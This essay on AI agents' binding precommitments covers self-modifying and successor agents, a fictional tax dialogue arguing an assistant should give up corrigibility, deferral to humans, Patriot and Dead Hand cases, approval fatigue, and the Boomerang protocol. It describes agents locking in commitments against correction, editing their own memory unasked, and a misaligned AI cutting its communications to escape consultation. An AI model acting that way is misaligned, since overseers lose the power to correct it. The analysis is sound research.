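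Article 36 of the Data Act may be deleted. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, a package of proposals published on 19 November 2025, would amend the Act, and a policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, lists the deletion among the changes. The paper supports the deletion and cites the Commission's view that the article is impracticable and creates legal uncertainty. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that critics find the requirements hard to reconcile with blockchains that are meant to be immutable and to have no central authority. This is a serious practical objection for vendors, but it also confirms that the article conflicts with the immutability that makes a commitment irrevocable.

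The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on the data part of the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Article 36 remains in force until a change agreed by the institutions takes effect.

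## Binding through self-modification and successor agents

A smart contract binds an agent by taking money out of its control. An agent could also bind itself by changing how it will later act. The agent selling the database licence, for example, could retrain itself to reject any offer below $9,000, even with no deposit at stake. It could also write that minimum into the notes it reads before each task, or hand the sale to a second agent whose only instruction is to enforce the minimum and which cannot change that instruction. Any of these would put the same pressure on the buyer as the deposit, if the buyer believed it would hold.

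### What agents can change in 2026

The easiest thing for an agent to change is its memory. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and calendar, and keeps it running as a personal assistant. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files, and that the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. According to OpenClaw, the program loads this file in normal sessions, so it affects the agent's behaviour. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it does. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that the agent updated seven such files on its own, including one with a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated.

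An agent like this can already give itself a standing instruction never to accept less than $9,000, but the instruction binds it only weakly, because either the user or the agent can delete it. The agent may also lose track of it, since *Agents of Chaos* found OpenClaw's memory fairly unreliable from one session to the next. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex also keep their lasting state in files that the user can see.

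Until someone changes a note, however, it can have more influence than anyone intended. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that when agents rewrote a user's claim as guidance for themselves, the claim became harder to control and the agents applied it to unrelated subjects. Editing the note reduced failures to the level seen when the claim stayed within one session. A minimum price saved during one sale might therefore be applied in another until someone found the note. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that errors in this kind of memory accumulate, and recommends separating memory checks from memory updates. By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that agents did not become less safe when they rewrote their own SOUL files, though the tests covered only a few open models and no other kind of memory.

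EvoClaw, a small add-on for OpenClaw, labels some of the beliefs in the file as core and prevents the agent from changing them. The user can still change them, so a minimum price stored there would bind the agent without being irrevocable.

Some agents can also rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents edit the program they run on and branch off new agents, but they can't edit the search process that selects which agents to develop further. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also change the procedure they use to make later changes. This matters for self-binding because an agent that can alter its editing procedure might remove its ability to undo its changes, while an agent with a fixed procedure can always undo them. Both are research systems built to improve at tasks, not to win negotiations. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of the agents it generates,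 according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), so its operators could return to an earlier one.

A change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be harder to remove because there would be no line of text to delete. The two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* that rewrite themselves to punish bullies might do so by changing their weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that retrains its own weights may drift from its original objective. But an agent built on a commercial model normally has no access to the weights, which stay on the company's servers. An agent running a freely available model on its own machine could train an altered copy, but its principal could switch back unless the agent also got rid of the original. Retraining oneself to gain a bargaining advantage is still hypothetical.

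### Successors with fixed orders

Agents in 2026 routinely start other agents and give them instructions. They don't normally start agents that nobody can redirect, although an enclave could make this possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that powerful AI systems might make commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. In its example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands total 120 per cent.

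A successor could handle conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to serve as commitment devices. But it is hard to prove what the successor will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a successor as complex as the agent that made it may be no easier to trust. The essay suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation in a way that lets the other side observe the details. One reader added that if the agent had committed to using a particular neural network, for example through a blockchain, the other side might only need to check how that network behaves.

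Checks like these require the other side's cooperation, and the target of a threat has little reason to help make it credible. According to the essay, AI systems will therefore probably find it easier to commit to deals than to extortion, except where a device is so simple that it needs little checking.

### Is it rational to become a threat-fulfiller?

Long before AI agents existed, philosophers debated whether people should bind themselves by changing their own dispositions. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their intentions from each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, because there is no point in threatening someone who is certain to ignore threats.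 But one day the threat-fulfiller has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die.

Parfit accepts that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but argues that it was irrational to refuse the coconut. He was responding to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Gauthier later allowed people to abandon a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives worse. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the threat-ignorer's life, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The disposition has done more good than harm, so refusing is still rational under Gauthier's revised rule, even though giving up the coconut would soon lead to freedom.

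In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit sees no reason to call this act rational. An agent that rewrites itself to resist threats runs a similar risk, because the change may affect much more than its response to threats.

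In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his earlier defence of threats, which he compares with assurances. Suppose one farmer helps with a second farmer's harvest in return for an assurance of help later. The second farmer is better off keeping his word than if he had never given it. Gauthier thinks this makes it rational for him to keep it, even if he is about to move away and would gain by breaking it. But suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour helps, and the neighbour refuses. Carrying out the threat would then ruin a lane he would rather have maintained alone. It would normally be irrational to carry out such a threat, so a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make it.

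Gauthier makes an exception for threats that are part of a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may gain enough from the policy to cover the cost of an occasional price war. But no policy could justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out.

If Gauthier is right, rationality prevents some of the worst threats, but self-modification could remove that protection. He discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a donor will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink it, because by morning you will already have the money or not. Gauthier thinks a rational person could decide to drink the toxin and then do it. But he observes that people who disagree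 could have themselves tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths, if the donor would accept that. An agent that could lock its own future behaviour could similarly bind itself to carry out threats that it could not otherwise sincerely make.

This gives some support to a ban on self-modification, but another of Gauthier's examples shows how such a ban might leave both sides worse off. Suppose B can help A now in return for A's help later. Without a deal, A gets 5 and B gets 9. If B helps and A returns the help, B gets 10, while A has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, for an average of 6.4. Both therefore gain from the deal. But if A can withdraw whenever returning the help would leave it with nothing, B gets nothing in those cases and only 8 on average. B then refuses the deal, and A gets 5.

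### An assistant that must promise to disobey

Locking in a disposition can also conflict with corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition of a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences.

A fictional dialogue set on 15 April 2040 shows why someone might want an assistant to give up corrigibility. A man asks his AI assistant about his tax return. The tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, even with AI auditors, so it has offered taxpayers a deal. If they agree not to cheat, it won't prosecute past fraud, and Congress will keep tax rates reasonable. The deal takes effect if 90 per cent of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. The man asks whether he could sign and cheat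 anyway. The assistant says it can sign only if it commits never to break the agreement, even if he orders it to, and that its signature will prove this commitment. He can't switch to another assistant afterwards, because a copy of this year's return must accompany the signature. The author concluded that corrigibility seems incompatible with this kind of cooperation.

An assistant can refuse to help with fraud and still be corrigible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, however malicious. Switching the assistant off wouldn't break the agreement, because it has only promised not to do something. The conflict is over retraining. Its signature would prove nothing if the man could retrain the assistant until it was willing to cheat, but making it impossible to alter would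 prevent anyone from correcting its other faults.

The assistant couldn't avoid the problem by staying corrigible itself and creating a successor that was not. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines corrigibility to require that any subagents or successors respect shutdown commands too. The paper also extends its mathematical guarantees to agents that create other agents, limiting the probability of a safety violation if the agents have learned their safety values accurately enough and plan well enough. A developer that enforced this definition would already have ruled out successors that nobody can switch off, but not a successor that holds out for 60 per cent until someone switches it off.

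Agents that serve the same person don't need binding promises to cooperate. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that copies of an AI that are all corrigible to one person could coordinate easily across large parts of the economy. However, this would put more of the economy under that person's control.

One reader of the tax dialogue was nervous about making any exception to corrigibility and suggested two alternatives. The first was escrow, in which a simple device holds resources and releases them under set conditions. Only the device, not the assistant, would be incorrigible. This works well if the device can detect whether someone has kept the agreement, but in the dialogue the authority can't reliably detect fraud. Suppose a taxpayer could save $8,000 by cheating, and auditors would catch him one time in ten and make him pay the tax he owed. He would gain $7,200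 on average, so he would have to deposit more than $72,000 to make cheating a losing bet. The assistant's promise would be much cheaper because the assistant already knows whether the return is honest.

The reader's second suggestion was to let the AI make very short commitments that nobody can override during a single transaction, such as a purchase. The dialogue already includes something like this, because the man's return for the year accompanies his signature. The commitment would have to last a little longer than a purchase, since the authority couldn't let anyone withdraw while it was counting signatures. Taxpayers could sign again each year. But short commitments can't secure promises about the distant future, such as Congress's promise to keep rates reasonable. The reader also wondered whether these two methods would be enough to keep corrigible assistants competitive.

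Another reader proposed keeping the AI corrigible but requiring every human party to the agreement to consent to any override. Between two parties, this works like a smart contract that needs both signatures to change. The tax agreement has millions of parties, so in practice nobody could override it. Requiring consent only from the man and the tax authority would be more practical, because the authority relies on the promise. Even then, if the assistant developed a dangerous fault, the authority could refuse to let him repair it or demand something in return. He would need to be free to shut the assistant down without asking anyone. That wouldn't harm the tax agreement, but it would harm one that required the assistant to do something later.

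A reader also suggested making AI systems corrigible except when someone orders them to break the law, but worried that this might give legislators too much power and that users might fool an assistant about which country it was in.

### Character traits and trained policies

Anyone writing a ban on self-binding has to decide which changes count. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an AI's values or decision theory as commitments, and even a resolution to be updateless. This makes sense in a commitment race, where it doesn't matter to the other side whether an agent refuses to give way because of a contract or because of its values. But if every firm disposition counts as a commitment, an assistant's firm refusal to lie does too.

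AI developers deliberately create such dispositions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, including honesty. The developer chose this trait, so the model hasn't bound itself. Anthropic expects to revise the document and can train later models differently, so the trait is revocable over months. During a single negotiation, however, neither the user nor the other side can change it.

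A rule against any disposition that nobody can change in time would ban honesty along with stubbornness. A rule that covered only changes an agent makes to itself would leave honesty alone, but it would also let a developer train an agent to demand 80 out of every 100. Other agents would face the same demand as if the agent had locked in the demand itself. If the aim is to prevent incompatible demands, the rule has to account for how a trained policy affects other parties and apply to developers as well as agents. Refusing to give in to blackmail is a harder case because it makes blackmail less attractive but, as in Parfit's story, can be disastrous if someone makes the threat anyway.

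How a company releases a model also affects how binding the model's character is. Users can't retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, so outsiders have more reason to believe that its character will last. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can retrain their own copy. This makes the model's character easier to undo, but others who deal with a copy can't be sure that it is the original version.

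### A ban that could backfire

Forbidding an AI to change itself can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that needs human approval to change its values and survives a war that kills everyone who could approve a change. The AI then cannot adopt a surrogate goal, which others could threaten instead of what it really cares about. The prohibition has become irrevocable because the people who could have lifted it are dead.

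The Center's suggested exception would apply only if the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans. The Center expects this to add very little risk of misalignment. However, the AI would have to judge both conditions itself. A misaligned AI could pass off some other change as a surrogate goal, or cut its own communications and then conclude that it couldn't reach anyone. Developers could reduce this risk by specifying the permitted change in advance, so that the AI would only have to judge whether it could check with humans.

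The exception might also come too late. The Center notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and an AI that has just been through a war has probably already made some. If developers want their AI to have this protection, they would do better to approve it while the AI can still consult them.

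## Leaving binding precommitments to humans

Under the third proposed limit, deferral, an agent may analyse and recommend a precommitment, but only an authorised human may make it binding. An AI that proposes a surrogate goal and waits for its developers to approve it is following this limit. Similarly, the agent selling the database licence could work out that a $3,000 deposit would support a minimum price of $9,000, write the contract and recommend it, but only its principal, or someone the principal had authorised, could send the deposit.

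Deferring to humans restricts who can make a precommitment but doesn't limit how firm it can be. Under this rule, a person can still approve a deposit that nobody can recover.

Approving a precommitment is harder than approving a single purchase. If an agent asks to buy a $200 train ticket, the principal can see the price and the ticket, and little else depends on the answer. If it recommends the deposit, the principal has to imagine how the negotiation might go. Suppose the buyer can't pay more than $8,000. Without the deposit, the principal would accept $8,000 and come out $2,000 ahead. With it, accepting would leave the principal with $5,000, which is less than the licence is worth, so there would be no sale. The same would happen if the buyer's agent had already locked in a maximum of $8,000. The principal couldn't see either problem from a request that showed only the amount and an approve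 button.

### Reasons for leaving the decision to a person

One reason is legitimacy. A precommitment can impose losses on people who had no say in it, such as the citizens of a country that has bound itself to retaliate. Even if those citizens have authorised their government to take that risk for them, they haven't authorised its software to do so.

Another reason to leave binding precommitments to humans is that voters, shareholders and courts can hold a person accountable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes two researchers who think AI could strengthen nuclear deterrence but still insist that "accountable humans" must decide whether to use the weapons.

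Asking a person also takes time, which may allow someone to notice a mistake or find out what the other side has done. This would help in a commitment race, where agents rush to bind themselves before the others do and so commit when they know least. But people who see an advantage in committing first have the same reason to hurry, and an agent that has to wait may get worse terms when it negotiates with an agent that doesn't.

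*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adds a reason that doesn't depend on moral or political values. It argues that people should normally accept the recommendations of an AI that has proved reliable, but that someone must be able to overrule it when it makes a mistake or goes outside its field.

None of this helps much if the person can't affect the outcome. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents to argue that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. Otherwise, overseers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

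### How consultation can fail

Clifton and colleagues point out that even an aligned AI that is supposed to consult its overseers might make a catastrophic decision. It may have too little time to ask. If two agents finish negotiating in seconds and a person takes an hour to reply, deferral effectively bans any precommitment that the person didn't approve beforehand. The person may also be unreachable, perhaps because a war has cut communications.

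Even if the agent can consult someone, its advice may shape that person's judgement. Suppose the licence agent reports that the buyer will probably pay $9,000 but doesn't mention that the buyer may have bound itself too. The principal may then approve the deposit for a bad reason, even though the report was true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two biases that make this worse. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and they often accept an automated system's suggestions even when these are wrong. A principal could guard against the first bias by writing down a minimum price before reading the agent's recommendation.

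Overseers may also bargain badly. A principal who is sure that the buyer will give in might order the deposit against the agent's advice, and an agent that defers would have to accept the order. Two human principals can also make incompatible commitments, just as two agents can.

### The Patriot missile and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification request but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power.

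The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery and couldn't see the full picture of the surrounding airspace. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports an assessment that a better-informed crew would have been more likely to override the classification.

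Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts more of the blame on the army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. In that mode it fires unless someone stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only if someone authorises it. Hawley argues that this difference can disappear in practice, because an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

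After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode, so his order was in effect an order to fire. A launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. An army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

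These two incidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, by the US Army Research Laboratory's count. After the second, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This was a strict form of deferral, and Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop after the order.

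People made the most important decisions well before the Tornado appeared, when they chose the criteria the system would use to identify a hostile missile. These criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, but the British inquiry thought they should have been based on the threat from Iraq. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented this mistake, because humans made it. When there is no time to consult anyone during an event, how well deferring to humans works depends on how carefully they set the conditions beforehand.

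### How closely people check what they approve

Recent evidence gives more reason to doubt last-minute approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

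Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, and testers might have been more careful with their own projects. But the decline over a session fits what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

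Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. A company could require human approval for precommitments and still have agents make them without it, because its staff had turned off the approval requests in a similar way.

However, people seem to treat larger decisions differently. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests to take individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The comparison is rough, since most individual actions are harmless and a user may reject a plan just to improve it. Still, a precommitment is more like a plan than a single command. Deferral is therefore more likely to work if the agent seldom asks and, when it does, explains what the commitment would require in different situations.

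Asking humans only rarely also has a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents the "irony of automation", an idea from 1983 that the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skills they need when it fails. A manager who leaves all routine negotiation to agents, and decides only once a year whether to lock in a demand, may not decide well.

### When people might bind themselves to defer to AI

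If people are poor overseers, it might be better to keep them out of some decisions. In a talk on *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argued that people using AI advice often mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice most often when they most need it. He compared them to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. In his view, people who know they have this weakness should precommit to defer to AI, and if they don't, third parties may make that commitment for them.

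The first part of this proposal is compatible with deferral to humans, because a person would make the precommitment. A commander who switches Patriot to automatic mode before an attack by many ballistic missiles does something similar. Hawley accepts that such an attack could overwhelm human operators and that trusting automation too little can also be dangerous. The second part is harder to reconcile with deferral, because if an outsider could hand a principal's decisions to an AI, the principal would no longer have the final say over its own commitments.

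Himmelreich's argument also requires the AI to have better judgment than the people it advises. Researchers can check this for medical diagnoses, but not for advice on a one-time confrontation between powerful AI systems. The choice may depend on how much risk the principal is willing to take, which the AI can't settle by being better informed. The case for binding oneself to follow an AI's advice is therefore strongest for frequent decisions with clear results, and weak for the rare, high-stakes precommitments that most need limits.

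### Threats that only a machine could make credible

If a human can call off a threat, others may doubt that it will be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated nuclear threat may be more credible than one that depends on a leader, because a computer won't take into account that launching would be irrational unless someone has programmed it to.

Deferral alone wouldn't prevent such a threat, because an authorised human could make the precommitment. A president, for example, could personally switch on a machine that nobody could then switch off. To rule this out, deferral has to be combined with a requirement that commitments stay revocable.

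The Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", was less automatic than its reputation suggests, because it left the final decision to launch to a human. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it treated them as dead and transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. The official could still have refused, and leaders who had died could not have overruled the official's decision.

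A human veto also doesn't remove all of a threat's force. In the earlier game of Chicken, B should swerve if the chance that A will go straight is above one in ten. Suppose a machine will carry out A's threat unless a person stops it, and that person would do so 85 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent chance that the person won't stop it is enough to make B swerve. If B would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, the threat would still work even if the person stopped it 99.8 per cent of the time. A government that keeps a veto may therefore lose little bargaining power when the threatened harm is enormous, but it still risks a catastrophe.

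Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the first version, he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one at the first sign of such an attack, and in the third, he adds that an AI system will launch it automatically. British participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said how strongly they would support defying it.

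The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first study, everyone read the version without a nuclear threat and then one of the other two, which stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study left out that statement, partly because a real system might have an override. The third study gave the second study's wording to members of parliament, who read all three versions.

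| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Significantly higher | No significant effect |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | 39.1% compared with 38.5%, not a significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |

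Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Members of parliament also found explicit threats more credible, though the effect was small.

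Automation made the politicians less willing to defy the threat, but oddly it didn't make them think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can reason with a computer. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Because automation didn't make the threat more credible, the researchers concluded that the incentive to automate launches is "somewhat limited".

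The experiments may also overstate what automation would achieve, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, and the rival might suspect a bluff. In the first study, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, though there was no significant difference among members of parliament. Fear of an accident may make the other side back down, but the government that owns the system should worry about an accident too.

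In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it was a computer error and didn't pass the warning on. An automatic system acting on the same data could have launched a nuclear strike. Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov doubted the warning, and a veto is only useful if the person who holds it is prepared to doubt the system.

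### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Rival governments have accepted one limit of this kind. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as reported in The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz write that France and the United Kingdom have made similar commitments. They don't list Russia, which inherited Dead Hand.

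This shows that rivals can agree to restrict automated commitments even while they compete over the weapons themselves. But this limit was probably unusually easy to accept. Leaders have their own reasons for not letting a computer start a nuclear war, and they lose little by ruling it out if automation wouldn't make their threats much more credible. A company whose agent could get better prices by committing first would lose more by accepting a similar limit.

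The statement was a declaration of principle and didn't provide for inspections. Satellite photos of missile silos can't show whether a launch order passes through a person or only through software. Even an inspector who saw the system working properly couldn't rule out a later update that removed the human step.

A government that wanted to use an automatic launch system for coercion would have to reveal that it had broken its word, because the system can't frighten a rival who doesn't know about it. But a government that only wanted to be sure of retaliating if its leaders died could build one in secret.

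The principle also leaves open what counts as control. Hawley complains that American air-defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years without a clear definition of the term, and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone at the controls. The 2024 principle covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still supply the warnings and analysis a leader relies on. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A leader in that position would formally be in control, but might be no better able to question a warning of attack than the Patriot crew were.

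The experts want both governments to prepare for such cases. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together might be easier to reach than broader agreements on either subject. Traditional arms control offers little to build on now, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

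## Commitments with delays, exits and fallbacks

Designers can also limit the damage from rash commitments without a ban. Some designs let agents commit but give them time to withdraw. Others leave the commitments unchanged but make the resulting conflict less destructive if they clash.

### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol adds a delay before a commitment takes effect. In a game of Chicken, it is as if a steering wheel thrown out of the window came back a minute later, and the driver could catch it or let it go. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a register run by an international body, which would record the time of each one and apply four rules:

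1. A new commitment is tentative for a fixed period, which its maker can't shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first.
4. An agent may let the maker of an earlier commitment make its decision depend on the agent's own later one, but the earlier maker can refuse.

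The agent seals a decision by mixing it with random characters and submitting a digital fingerprint of the result. The decision is kept secret because an agent that could prove early that it would not withdraw could frighten the other side into withdrawing, and agents would then race to prove it first. A timelock on a smart contract instead delays the exit from a commitment that is already binding.

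Suppose A and B are dividing the pie of 100 from the earlier model, each would lose 50 in a conflict, and the delay is one hour. A publishes a demand for 80 at noon. B hasn't seen it and publishes a demand for 80 two seconds later. If these demands were binding at once, A and B would already be in conflict, but the delay gives them almost an hour to notice that the demands add up to 160. B's demand becomes final after A's, so B can submit "withdraw if A keeps its demand", but A can't make its decision depend on B's. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first.

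| | B keeps its demand whatever A does | B withdraws if A keeps its demand |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its demand | −50, −50 | 80, 20 |
| A withdraws | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |

B never does worse by choosing the conditional decision, and gets 70 more if A keeps its demand. A can work this out, so it keeps its demand and gets 80.

The delay has prevented a conflict, but A's two-second lead was still worth 60, so agents would still hurry to publish demands before thinking them through. Rule 4 could undo some of the harm from hasty demands. Suppose B thinks of a joint project that would be worth 85 to A and 30 to B. To take part, A would have to withdraw its demand. Without the rule, A couldn't do this safely, because B might then drop the project and keep its own demand for 80. With the rule, A can withdraw on condition that B's offer becomes final. A might still refuse, hoping for better terms, and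 the two could haggle until time ran out, so the system would need a deadline for last offers.

### Committing somewhere else

The protocol only works if agents don't bind themselves outside the system. Suppose B uses another blockchain to post a bond of 75 that it will lose if it withdraws its demand. Withdrawing would now leave B with −55, worse than the −50 from a conflict, so B will keep its demand whatever A does. If A sees the bond in time, its best choice is to withdraw and take 20, so B wins despite having been second. But A can post a bond too, and if neither sees the other's in time, they are back in an ordinary commitment race.

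An agent could also get around the secrecy rule without leaving the system. It could announce that it will keep its demand and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit that decision. Other agents would believe the announcement because they trusted the intermediary. They couldn't use the announcement to cancel the commitment, because only the intermediary would know the random characters needed to prove what the sealed decision was. If a developer had trained an agent never to back down, that agent wouldn't need an intermediary.

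Users of the system could punish anyone who makes commitments elsewhere. Commitments made through smart contracts, which others can inspect, would be easier to punish than those an agent makes by staking its reputation on never giving way. Punishing also has downsides for the punisher, so each user would prefer to leave it to the others. Agents would probably be most willing to join before they knew whether the rules would favour them.

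Boomerang therefore needs much the same enforcement as a ban on irrevocable commitments, since both fail if agents can bind themselves unobserved. But it restricts agents less, because they can still make firm commitments as long as they wait an hour.

### Why promising to withdraw doesn't settle the matter

Agents may be unwilling to make the seemingly simpler promise to withdraw if their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent may expect others to exploit this exit by demanding more, and so stick with an unconditional demand. The promise therefore might not help the two AI systems, described earlier, that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource.

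In the pie model, if B knows that A will withdraw, B can firmly demand 80 and get it. If both agents have promised to withdraw, they can start again and split the pie equally. If neither has, each loses 50. These payoffs are the same as in the original choice between waiting and locking in a demand, so the agents are still in a race, but now each wants to be the one that hasn't promised to withdraw. Boomerang avoids this by using the clock to decide which agent can make its withdrawal conditional, so the faster agent gets 80.

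### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents could instead keep their demands and change what happens when the demands clash. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is a safe Pareto improvement if this is true no matter how the parties would have bargained, so they can accept it without first agreeing on who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea a formal definition. They imagine players who delegate a game G to representatives, without knowing what the representatives will do. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives reach and uᵢ for the payoff to player i. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

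uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i.

The definition allows the two sides to be equal. To count as a strict improvement, the new game must also have some chance of making at least one player better off.

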